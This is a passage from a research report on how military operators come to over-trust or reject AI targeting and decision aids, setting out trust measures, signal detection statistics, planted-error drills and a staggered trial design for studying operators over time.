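Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on having too few defenders and so held aircraft back. That was a reasonable guess, but it led them to correct the wrong decision. Something similar could happen in a headquarters that uses one aid to find targets and another to choose weapons. If a strike fails because the first aid gave the wrong location for the target, the staff might start to doubt the second. They would then ignore good advice on weapons while still accepting bad locations.

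The study is weaker evidence about delay than its title suggests. Every player received the final score at the end, so the study had no comparison group that received immediate feedback on each decision. Players could also watch a running score. The researchers inferred blame from what players did, and did not analyse the players' answers about their trust in each adviser. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games but did not prove that it was best. The experiment does show that people can respond strongly to failure without fixing its cause. In combat, the delay may be days instead of minutes, with hundreds of other decisions in between.

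### When people reject good advice

Visible danger could also make people rely less on their aids. Israeli personnel were already less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI, and signs of enemy interference might add to this reluctance. An enemy also benefits if it makes staff afraid to use aids that their military depends on.

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence of this, though from civilian airline pilots. Thirty pilots flew a simulator in which the researchers created false warnings and guidance. In one flight, the collision-avoidance system repeatedly told them to climb or descend to avoid aircraft that did not exist. Most realised that the warnings were false. Nearly all still obeyed them until they changed the system's settings, because pilots must follow such instructions, so this is another case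 of people relying on a system they did not trust.

After an average of four to five of these instructions, 26 of the 30 pilots turned the system down so that it no longer told them what to do. Eleven ended the flight with it switched off. This was a reasonable response to constant false alarms, but it removed protection against a real collision. Twenty-eight of the pilots thought the attack had made the aircraft less safe.

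Some pilots also came to distrust equipment that was working. In another flight, the researchers falsified one of the two parts of the landing guidance, and 26 pilots broke off their first approach. Eight of them later used the part that was still correct. Another 11 abandoned the whole system and used other methods, because they couldn't tell exactly what was wrong. The Berlin students, by contrast, had kept trusting the functions that had not failed, possibly because they could see which function had.

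The pilots knew that the study was about cyberattacks, which probably made them more willing to doubt their instruments. They also flew alone on gaming computers, without the co-pilot they would normally consult. Smith and colleagues note that they measured trust only during the flight and could not assess how long the distrust would last.

Some people may reject an aid after it fails, while others carry on as before. The National Academies report that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and that their general tendency to trust does not explain the split well. The committee also notes that people may distrust an AI because it uses information they can't see. If jamming keeps most reports from reaching an officer, correct advice based on those reports could look wrong.

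Longer experience might reduce such distrust. *A Stable Nuclear Future*, a 2019 paper on autonomous systems and AI, describes evidence of a "trust gap" towards military drones. Some military personnel disputed this evidence, saying that people in the field were learning to trust these aircraft.

The experiments suggest that operators can rely on a system too much or too little, depending largely on what they can see. The officers who received no warning of an attack sometimes overrelied on the system, while the pilots who received repeated false warnings turned their systems down or off. A unit could do both in a single day, first accepting the system's errors because nobody has noticed them and then rejecting the system once somebody does.

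Whether rejecting the aid is a mistake depends on how well people perform without it. The hurried analyst in the earlier hypothetical case was right 85 times in 100. If enemy interference lowers the detector's accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, an analyst who stops using it will make 15 errors per hundred instead of 10. If lack of sleep has also reduced the analyst's own accuracy to 75 percent, the analyst will make 25. But if the enemy has caused the detector to err mainly on missile launchers, the analyst may do better to ignore it for those and keep using it for everything else.

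## What a study of operators over time would need to measure

An operator who accepts more of an aid's advice in June than in January may have learned when to rely on the aid, or may have stopped checking its advice. Researchers would need more than one measure to tell which, because they would have to know how often the advice was right, how often the operator would have been right alone, and what the operator did before deciding.

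| Measure | What it can reveal | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Whether operators think the aid is dependable and feel they understand it | People often act against their stated trust, as the Army aviators did |
| Acceptance of correct and wrong advice | Overreliance and aversion, separately | Someone has to know the right answer |
| Targets missed when the aid is silent | Omission errors | Someone has to know what the aid missed |
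| Checking recorded in system logs | Whether operators open the source data before they decide | People can open an image without taking it in |
| Decision time | Whether operators slow down for doubtful cases | A fast decision can be skilled or careless |
| Workload | Whether people check less because they are busy | Being busy does not show that they checked less |
| Operator's confidence | Whether people know when they are likely to be wrong | Confident people can be wrong |
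| Unaided test | Skill decay | It says nothing about how people use the aid |
| Recovery after the aid fails | Whether reliance returns to a sensible level, and how fast people adjust to working alone | Real failures are rare and come at unpredictable times |
| The aid's accuracy, by version and condition | Whether the aid changed instead of the operator | It says nothing about the operator |

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

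The simplest case to analyse is one in which the operator makes a judgement before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only disagreements between the two are informative, because when they agree, the final decision does not show whether the advice had any influence.

Two rates summarise the disagreements, much like the ratios in the study of drone-intrusion displays. *H* is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, counting only advice that contradicts the first judgement. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people tell two kinds of thing apart, converts them into a measure of sensitivity, *d′*, and a measure of bias, *c*:

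*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 30 per cent becomes −0.52. A *d′* of 0 means the operator accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice, and a higher value means the operator is better at telling the two apart. A negative *c* means the operator tends to accept advice, whatever its quality.

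Suppose an analyst becomes more accepting over six months:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (*H*) | 90% | 97% |
| Wrong advice accepted (*F*) | 30% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 1.63 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.38 | −1.07 |
| Accuracy if 95% of the advice is correct | 89% | 94% |
| Accuracy if 60% of the advice is correct | 82% | 74% |

The analyst is right after accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the first accuracy figure for January is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 0.89. The same calculation gives the other accuracy figures.

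The analyst's sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, falls only a little. Most of the change is in bias, meaning that the analyst is much more willing to accept advice. They accept twice as much wrong advice as before, but accuracy still improves as long as more than about 81 per cent of the advice that contradicts the analyst is correct. Until the aid got worse, a commander who looked only at results would think that the analyst was improving.

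The change would be even harder to see in a unit's overall record, because the table covers only disagreements, and the analyst and the aid usually agree. If the analyst alone is right 85 times in 100 and the aid's errors are unrelated to the analyst's, an aid that is correct in 95 per cent of disagreements is right about 99 per cent of the time overall, and one that is correct in 60 per cent of them is right just under 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy over all decisions would rise from 98.1 per cent in January to 98.9 per cent in June, according to a formula in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). If the aid's overall accuracy then fell to just under 90 per cent, the June analyst would make about 74 errors per thousand decisions, compared with 56 for the January analyst.

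Is the June analyst over-reliant? That depends on how good the advice is and what each mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for the best threshold in a checking task. Rewritten for accepting advice, it becomes

best *c* = ln[((1 − *q*) × *L*) / (*q* × *M*)] / *d′*

where *q* is the share of contradicting advice that is correct, *L* is the loss from accepting wrong advice and *M* is the loss from rejecting correct advice. If *q* is 95 per cent and the two losses are equal, the best value for the June analyst is −1.81, so this analyst should accept advice even more readily. If accepting wrong advice is 19 times as costly, the best value is 0, and the analyst was already too accepting in January. Researchers therefore have to settle what the errors cost before they can call a change in bias a problem.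 For a strike on a building, that is a decision for commanders and lawyers as much as for psychologists.

Real people may be much worse than this analyst at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, so people mostly kept their own answers. Having already committed to an answer may have made them reluctant to change it.

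### When there is no first judgement

Maven's users don't give their own judgement before they see its boxes, so a study could hide the boxes on a random sample of images until the analyst has marked each image. But asking for a first answer might make people more careful, so the researchers would also need to show the boxes from the start on some images with known answers.

The workflow that Berger and colleagues recommend would produce first judgements as a by-product. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. The workflow was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But it needs a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, and it was about 12 points less accurate on cases where the AI was wrong. That weakness is especially important for a headquarters that expects an enemy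 to corrupt its software.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. Suppose an analyst mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, the aid then makes the same mistake, and the analyst approves the target. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used an older definition, which counts this as overreliance because the analyst followed wrong advice. Another ten used a newer definition, which excludes it because the advice didn't change the analyst's decision, and two used a third. The West Point error rates were hard to interpret partly because of this disagreement, and a two-year study should choose its definition before it starts.

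A study would need a separate pair of rates for omission errors. In images where the aid has drawn no boxes, *H* would be the share of real launchers that the analyst finds, and *F* the share of harmless objects that the analyst reports as launchers. Combining these with the rates for advice would be a mistake, because the Berlin students learned to doubt only the function that had failed them.

### Logs, time and workload

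System logs can record what an operator does before deciding. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people, 11 of them with military service, directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The software suggested flight paths, some of which were useful and some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could open and inspect a suggestion before deciding, or accept or reject it unread.

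Participants inspected 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions. They answered 119 sets without reading them and rejected 96 of those. After inspecting a suggestion, they accepted good paths more than two and a half times as often as poor ones. A count of rejections alone would not have distinguished people who had found a fault in the path from those who had never looked at it.

Logs can't show whether someone took in the information they opened. The Berlin researchers checked this by stopping the simulation and asking the students what they had seen. Peh and colleagues build a similar check into a test of how well people work with AI. After submitting a piece of work, the candidate loses access to the AI and answers short questions about the work. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes the work, even when the work is wrong. An analyst who has just approved a target could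 be asked which features identified it, or how old the image was. Doing this after every approval would be too disruptive, but a few times a week might be enough to notice a decline in how much analysts take in.

Decision time is most informative when compared between correct and wrong recommendations. If an analyst takes 20 seconds over correct ones and 45 over wrong ones, the analyst is noticing something about the wrong ones, as the Berlin students who caught the error did. If both take 20 seconds in June, the analyst may no longer be noticing the difference. Average speed is a poor target because, as Peh and colleagues point out, a person who passes on the AI's output unread will always be the fastest.

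Workload helps explain the other measures, because an officer who checks less during an offensive may simply have less time. The usual questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people how demanding a task was. In the drone experiment, average scores were 57 with eight drones and 51 with four, a difference that could be due to chance, and people treated the suggestions much the same in both conditions. Hartzler and colleagues think the task was too easy to make anyone choose between checking and doing something else. A targeting system could also track workload without a questionnaire by recording how many recommendations were waiting at each decision.

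Measuring confidence is useful mainly for showing when analysts misjudge their own skill. Before an unaided test, researchers could ask analysts how many of 50 launchers they expect to find. If the predictions stay at 43 while the results drop from 43 to 35, the analysts are losing skill without noticing, a possibility Macnamara and colleagues raised.

### Trust questionnaires for military testing

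According to Mezzacappa et al. (2025), the US defence department's strategy for responsible AI lists service members' trust as one of its tenets and calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring. Military testers therefore have a reason to measure trust, even though it does not reliably predict behaviour.

One questionnaire made for them is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon. People rate nine statements from 1 to 7, so the test is short enough to repeat every month. Four statements cover understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five cover performance, such as "The system performs consistently".

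Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether the scores match what people do. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of live cartridges from empty casings, with an automated helper that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. In the first round, people chose for each item whether to let the helper sort it. In the second, they had to commit to the helper or to manual sorting for four items at a time, with error penalties of 1 to 100 points.

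After the first round, trust had fallen among people with the poor helper but not among those with the good one. After the second, it had fallen in both groups. The good helper was as accurate as before, so the new way of working with it, or the penalties, may have lowered trust. A study of operators could find the same drop in trust when a headquarters changes its procedures but not its software.

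Final TOAST scores had practically no correlation with reliance (*r* = −0.03). However, Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how strongly a person's choice of manual sorting responded to the size of the penalty. Someone who always used the helper and someone who never used it would both show no response and get the same score. The result therefore does not establish that TOAST fails to predict how much people use an aid, but it does show that nobody should assume TOAST predicts this.

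General statements also make calibration hard to judge, because "The system performs consistently" has no correct score. A study could add a question about how many of the last 100 detections in snow were right, then compare the operator's estimate with the logs, as Skitka did when she asked students how many events their aid had announced. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, is developing a questionnaire tied to a particular machine and task. Early pilot results were encouraging, although some participants seemed to have copied and pasted their answers.

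Trust ratings taken during the task are closer in time to the behaviour, but people tire of giving them. Hartzler and colleagues found that unread acceptance was more common when people had just reported high trust. However, participants often ignored the flashing prompt to rate their trust until a researcher reminded them, and officers in a real battle would have better reasons to ignore it.

### Planting errors on purpose

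A good aid rarely makes mistakes, so waiting for them takes a long time, and they may be too varied to compare. In a planted-error test, evaluators avoid these problems by inserting recommendations they know are wrong.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes making this a routine exercise. An organisation decides what kind of mistake to insert, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm afterwards and then helps people who missed the mistake. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In its medical example, an AI that drafts doctors' emails would put a small but important error into about one in a thousand drafts, and the system would block the email if the doctor tried to send it.

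Hunter and colleagues also describe a military version, in which operators watch for hostile activity with an AI that combines satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance. The planted errors would range from slightly overemphasising a harmless signal to mistakes that could be lethal. They insist that such drills take place only in training, but suggest making them long enough to require sustained attention. They worry that the drills could make people anxious or too suspicious of the AI, or drive them to use unmonitored AI systems instead. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial.

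One weakness of the pass mark they suggest is that users pass by reporting every planted mistake, so someone who rejected all the AI's advice would pass. Peh and colleagues make the general point that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. They propose placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring responses to those too. For an analyst, these might be correct reports of launchers in unlikely places.

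The second weakness is that missing a planted error does not prove overreliance. Hunter and colleagues define a person as over-reliant only if that person would have done better alone. Suppose analysts accept 40 per cent of the false launchers that the software has boxed. If other analysts, who see the same images without boxes, mistake 25 per cent of them for launchers, the boxes account for only 15 of the 40 percentage points. A drill therefore needs a comparison group, or earlier unaided results on similar images.

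Producing the errors for such a study can also be difficult. Hunter and colleagues got a 2024 chatbot, GPT-4o Mini, to give false medical answers by instructing it to mislead the user. When Peh and colleagues told a current model to state a falsehood in October 2026, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. Peh and colleagues now let the model reply normally and use ordinary code to insert the error afterwards. For a targeting aid, the most realistic source of errors would be its own past mistakes.

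### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airports have for years tested security officers by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether the officer notices. The officer finds out immediately whether the item was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses four years of these tests at one European airport, with about 1.2 million fake threats and 728 officers. This is by far the largest body of evidence on planted tests in daily work, but it measures whether people find threats themselves, not whether they catch an aid's mistakes.

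The scores did reflect real ability. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests. An officer whose score on the fake images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. But officers caught a larger share of the fake images than of the real items, so the score is too high an estimate of the share of real threats they would stop.

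It took about 100 fake images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between officers' scores came from real differences and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

These numbers show how slow a cautious drill would be. The airport put fakes into 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, and at the Army's hoped-for pace of 72 seconds per decision, a targeting officer would meet 100 planted errors in about 69 hours. At one in a thousand, it would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. (Targeting might need more or fewer than 100, since the figure depends on how much people differ and how hard the test is.)

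The average detection rate at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell why. Officers may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the fakes, since the airport was required to replace only a small part of the collection each year. Scores near the maximum also made it harder to tell officers apart, and by the last six months it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Any study that reuses its planted errors will have the same difficulty separating skill from recognition. If analysts catch 60 per cent of the errors in January and 80 per cent in December, the study can attribute the rise to skill only if some of the December errors are new to them.

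Planting errors also changes how the people being tested behave. Airports use fake threats partly to keep officers alert, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. An analyst who knows that one recommendation in 35 is a planted error will probably check more than a colleague in an untested unit. Buser and colleagues also had no usable record of false alarms, so they could not calculate *d′* or tell whether an officer with a high score was better at spotting threats or just stopped more bags.

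### Skill without the aid, and recovery

A study would need to test operators without the aid, both to track skill decay and to judge overreliance, which depends partly on how well they would do alone. As their unaided skill fades, following the same aid can change from a mistake to a sensible choice. A researcher who measured only how often operators accepted its advice would miss that they had become dependent on the aid.

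Like refresher practice, the test should start from raw material. It should also last long enough to distinguish a lost habit, which might hurt performance for only the first 20 minutes, from a lost skill, which would hurt it all afternoon.

A study would also need to measure how reliance recovers after a failure, which researchers could do by tracking *H* and *F* at intervals until both settle. If *F* drops from 60 to 20 per cent and *H* stays at 97, the operator has learned to spot bad advice. If *H* also falls to 50, the operator has begun to reject advice in general. Hartzler and colleagues saw a small effect of this second kind within 12-minute missions, where people whose first suggestions were poor went on to reject more of the good ones later. Nobody knows how long such an effect would last in a headquarters, so researchers have good reason to keep measuring after trust scores have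 returned to normal.

### Keeping track of the aid

Any of these measures can change because the software changed. The study therefore needs to log which version produced each recommendation and under what conditions, and to test each version regularly on cases with known answers. It should report the results separately by factors such as weather, sensor, region and type of target, because an average can hide a failure on one type, such as launchers.

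A study would need a large sample for each condition, and new samples every time the software is updated. Peh and colleagues note that if something does not happen in five test runs, this shows only that its true rate is below 45 per cent. By the same calculation, a new version would have to get 59 cases in a row right to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below 5 per cent.

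Changes that seem trivial can also affect the AI's answers. In one task that Peh and colleagues tested, adding six facts to the background material cut the rate of a particular fault from nine runs in ten to four in ten, even though the facts had no bearing on what the human had to do.

The log should include the aid's stated confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can sometimes help people more than a more accurate one, if its confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong. An update could therefore make errors harder to spot without changing accuracy, by giving wrong detections the same 95 per cent score as correct ones. Operators would then accept more bad advice even though they were as careful as before.

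### Establishing the right answer in combat

Most of these measures depend on knowing whether the advice was correct. The organisers of an exercise can check the advice against where they placed the launchers, but in combat somebody has to check it afterwards using later imagery, captured material, intercepted messages or reports from the ground.

The first difficulty is that armed forces examine most closely the targets they have struck. Suppose that in both January and June the aid contradicts the invented analyst 1,000 times and is right 900 times. In January the analyst accepts 840 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. In June the analyst accepts 933, of which 60 are wrong. Reviewers who checked only accepted targets would see the error rate rise from 3.6 to 6.4 per cent, which might just mean that the aid had got somewhat worse. They would also have to check a random sample of rejected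 recommendations to discover that the analyst now accepts 60 per cent of wrong advice instead of 30. Nobody has an operational reason to check those, so someone would have to order it.

Reviewers' mistakes can make a careful operator look careless. If 5 per cent of the contradicting advice is wrong, and the reviewers independently misjudge 5 per cent of cases, then about half of the advice they label wrong was correct. The January analyst, who accepts 90 per cent of correct advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, would appear to accept 60 per cent of wrong advice. Reviewers have to be more accurate as the aid becomes more accurate, and a decoy good enough to fool the software may also fool them.

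Reviewers should not see what the aid recommended or what the operator decided, since either could sway them. When the evidence is ambiguous, they should record "unknown" rather than guess, and the researchers should report how many cases are unknown and whether they cluster. Cases under heavy camouflage or jamming are the hardest to resolve afterwards, but dropping them would remove the conditions the study most needs to cover.

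A decision can also be reasonable and still turn out wrong. If the only available image showed a launcher and the crew drove it away ten minutes later, the analyst made no error. The study should save everything the operator could have opened at the time, and score the decision against both that record and what was actually there. At Minab, this would have meant recording whether the reviewers could have opened the newer images of the school on their own screens.

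Some decisions may have no right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed measures of reliance mostly for tasks with a fixed correct answer and a yes-or-no choice. Deciding whether an object was a launcher fits that description, but deciding whether destroying it justified the risk to the family next door does not, and experienced officers and lawyers may disagree about it in good faith. The best a study could do is have several such officers and lawyers judge the same file independently, without the aid's recommendation, and see whether the answers of operators who use the aid drift away from the range of theirs over time.

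## How such a study could be designed and where it could be run

Researchers can separate the effect of an aid from that of a busier season or a harder test if different units start using the aid at different times. The simplest study, which would test operators before they receive the aid and again nine months later, could not show which of these had caused any change.

### From the first test to the last

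Suppose an army is about to give a targeting aid to 20 similar staffs with seven operators each. Researchers randomly divide the staffs into four groups. Group A starts using the aid right after the first round of tests, and another group starts every three months after that. The table shows how many months each group has used the aid in its daily work by each round of tests.

| Group | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
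|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each round takes about a day. In the morning, operators work unaided from raw images. In the afternoon, they use the aid in a simulator, where evaluators have planted errors among its recommendations. Groups that don't yet have the aid at work also take the afternoon test, after a short lesson, to give the study a baseline for how often operators accept the aid's errors.

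Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial, after the staircase shape in the table. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard explain in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2019) that units in such a trial switch in only one direction, so a study of skill decay would have to add a period without the aid. After month 12, the researchers could draw lots again, have half of the staffs work without the aid for four weeks, and test them on the first day, after a week and at the end. If results start low but recover within days, operators have probably lost a habit rather than a skill. The staffs that kept the aid would take the same unaided tests for comparison. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial had no such comparison, because Pedersen and colleagues put every doctor through the phases in the same order.

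The last tests would follow a deployment, one round soon after a unit returns and another six months later. They could show whether operators still catch errors after combat. They would be weaker evidence of what caused any change, because researchers can't assign deployments at random and units that went to war will differ from the others in many ways.

### Separating the aid from the passage of time

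Suppose all four groups accept 5 per cent of planted errors at the start. At month 9, group A accepts 14 per cent, B 12 per cent, C 10 per cent and D 8 per cent. Group D has not used the aid at work, so its rise of three points must have another cause, such as a busier season. Group A's rate rose by nine points over the same nine months. The extra six points are the best estimate of the effect of nine months of daily use.

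Adjusting for changes over time can reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, use the example of a British trial in which ten midwifery teams received training at different times. The training encouraged them to offer a procedure that makes doctors less likely to have to induce labour. The share of women who had the procedure was 44.3 per cent without the training and 46.4 per cent with it, an odds ratio of 1.11. But the procedure was also becoming more common among teams that had not yet had the training, and the figures for trained teams came mostly from later months. Adjusting for this trend changed the odds ratio to 0.78, which would mean that the training had made the procedure less common. Neither result was statistically significant, so the trial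 does not show that the training backfired.

The trial also shows how hard it is to measure an effect that changes over time. When Hemming and colleagues let the effect of training vary during the study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio in week 20 ran from 0.21 to 3.49, which is too wide to be useful. For a decision aid, the change over time is the main question. Researchers would need less data if they assumed that the effect grows in a straight line, but they would then misread an effect that appeared in the first month and stayed level.

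The study depends on drawing lots to decide which staffs get the aid first. Commanders will want to give it to units that are about to deploy, but those units may already be busier or better trained. The researchers could sort the staffs by deployment date and draw lots among those with similar dates. If a commander swaps two staffs anyway, the main analysis should keep both in the groups they were drawn into.

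Staffs that have never used such an aid may also be hard to find. The US Marine Corps has already opened Maven to all its commands, so an American study might have to follow a new function, such as a tool for ranking weapons, or work with students at a military school.

### A model with operator, time and software version

A simple model for the results of the planted-error tests is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*(round) + *d* × *m* + *g*(version) + *u*(operator)

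where *p* is the chance that an operator accepts a planted error. The left side is the log-odds, which converts a percentage to a scale with no upper or lower limit. On this scale, 5 per cent is −2.94 and 10 per cent is −2.20.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | The starting level for a typical operator, in the first round, with the first software version and no daily use |
| *b*(round) | The change since the first round that affects everyone, whether or not they use the aid at work |
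| *d* × *m* | The effect of *m* months of daily use, where *d* is the change per month |
| *g*(version) | How much easier or harder it is to spot errors in this software version than in the first |
| *u*(operator) | How much more or less accepting this operator is than a typical one |

The study's main aim is to estimate *d*. If *d* is 0.062, a typical operator's acceptance rate would rise from 5 to 10 per cent in a year. This is a mixed-effects model because *a*, *b*, *d* and *g* are the same for everyone, while *u* varies from person to person around an average of zero. If *u* has a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of operators would start with acceptance rates between 1.9 and 12.5 per cent.

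A full analysis would include a similar term for each staff, because colleagues share a commander and working habits. It could also let *d* differ between operators, because an average of zero could mean that nobody changed, or that half became careless while the other half learned to spot the aid's mistakes.

If every staff receives a software update on the same day, the formula can't separate the effect of a more misleading version from that of a more difficult month. Updates may also be frequent. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes the ability to deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release" a main purchasing criterion, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The software could therefore change several times between two rounds of tests.

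Software updates during the study could change how operators behave, so researchers could keep the first version running in the simulator and use it for half of each afternoon's test. If operators accept more of that version's errors in month 12 than in month 0, a change in the software being tested can't be the reason, although they may have picked up habits from newer versions. The army could also stagger the updates, but withholding one that fixes a dangerous fault would be hard to defend.

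### How many operators?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in accepted planted errors from 5 to 10 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it if it is real, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of tests in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent (two-sided) and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.10, this gives about 432 tests per period.

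That number assumes that the tests are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person. Twenty tests of one operator tell the researchers less than single tests of 20 operators, because a careless person tends to be careless throughout. To correct for this, they multiply by

1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

where *k* is the number of tests per operator and *r* is the correlation between two tests of the same operator. With 20 tests and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The study then needs about 1,250 tests per period, or 63 operators. Giving each operator 40 tests would reduce this only to 53 operators.

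The calculation treats the two periods as if they involved different people. Testing the same operators twice can reduce the number, because each person's lasting tendencies largely cancel out when the researchers compare that person's two results. The saving depends on how stable those tendencies are:

| Correlation between an operator's tests in different periods | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no stable tendencies) | 63 |
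| 0.05 | 42 |
| 0.08 | 29 |

Similarity between colleagues further increases the number of operators required. If the test results of two different operators in the same seven-person staff have a correlation of just 0.02, the multiplier rises from 2.9 to 5.3, and a study that tests different people in each period needs 115 operators. A staggered trial also has to estimate the time trend, which takes more data than comparing two periods. Researchers should run a small pilot to estimate the correlations, then simulate the whole trial before choosing a sample size.

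The Norwegian trial shows how easily a study can end up too small. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, to detect a rise in detection from 30 to 35 per cent. The formula above gives about 1,370. The two groups together would reach that number, but on this plan each group alone had only about an even chance of detecting the rise. (They later increased the total by about a fifth.)

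An operator would have to judge 200 recommendations to see twenty planted errors at a rate of one in ten. At 72 seconds each, that takes four hours, which fits into an afternoon. But this error rate is more than three times the airport's and will probably make operators warier than they are at work. Comparing the groups would still be fair, because they all face the same rate, but their acceptance rates may be lower than they would be at work.

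### People who leave and people who learn the test

A study that lasts more than a year will lose some operators to new postings. Less skilled replacements can lower a unit's average even if nobody gets worse, so the study should report changes in individuals separately from changes in units. Newcomers should take the unaided test in their first week, and operators who move should keep taking the tests in their new posts if they are willing.

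Some operators will drop out, and they may differ from those who stay. If 80 of 100 operators take the last test and accept 8 per cent of planted errors, the rate for all 100 would be 7 per cent if the missing 20 operators would have accepted 3 per cent of the errors, and 10.4 per cent if they would have accepted 20 per cent. Publishing that range is more honest than assuming that the missing operators resemble the rest. Operators who stay but switch the aid off, as some cautious drivers apparently did with Volvo's system, should remain in their group's results, because an army that issues an aid to a whole staff will have sceptics too.

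Repeated tests may also train people, as a single failure of the aid did in Berlin. The staggered design removes most of this practice effect from the comparison, since every group takes the same tests. To measure the effect, researchers could have a random quarter of the operators skip the middle rounds. If these operators accept more errors than their colleagues in month 12, the testing has probably kept the others alert. Operators should not learn their scores during the study, except that anyone who accepts most of the false targets needs to know before deploying.

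Operators may also learn to recognise planted errors by some telltale sign, such as an unusually sharp image. After the last round, the researchers could show each operator 20 errors, half planted and half real mistakes by the aid, and ask which are which. Someone guessing will get about ten right. If many operators get 17 or 18 right, the later results are not reliable.

A unit's mission may also change, for example from watching a desert border to watching a port, so each round could include one standard scenario and another based on the unit's current work. If results fall only in the second, the work has probably become harder, but if they fall in both, the operators have more likely changed.

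### Why planted errors should stay out of live strikes

If an evaluator planted a false launcher in a live targeting system and the operator approved the strike, only a software block would stop it. In this study, 140 operators would face a total of 14,000 planted errors over five rounds. If they accepted 10 per cent, the block would have to stop strikes on 1,400 false targets. A block that works 999 times in 1,000 would be expected to let one or two of those strikes through.

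A false detection could also do harm before anyone approves a strike, because another officer might see it and move a drone or warn a nearby unit. Officers who know some live detections are fake might hesitate over a real launcher that is about to fire.

Simulators and exercises avoid these dangers if they run on a separate network with no connection to weapons. Planted errors would also fit training that units need anyway, since the National Academies recommended practising with simulated scenarios that include unusual cases and unexpected events. The Air Force's DASH trials, which already compare battle managers' work with and without AI, would be a good place for a pilot study.

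People may be more careful in a simulator than at work. Researchers can check this without planting anything in live operations by comparing how often analysts open the source image in each setting. If analysts open it for 90 per cent of recommendations in the simulator but 50 per cent at work, the simulator test overstates how careful they are at work.

### Consent, secrecy and independence

A captain whose colonel recommends a study may not feel free to refuse. The Pentagon's instruction on research with human subjects, 3216.02, therefore bars superiors from influencing whether their subordinates take part. An army could make the tests a compulsory part of training and ask for consent only to use the results in research. In the Norwegian trial, doctors similarly consented to the use of data that a national registry already collected. Operators should know that some recommendations in the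 simulator will be false, but not which ones.

People will behave differently, or refuse to take part, if a bad score could hurt their chances of promotion. Individual results should go to researchers outside the chain of command, while commanders see only averages. Even an average can expose someone in a staff of seven, so combining results from several staffs would be safer. The warning to an operator with dangerously poor results is a difficult exception, and the consent form should explain who would receive it.

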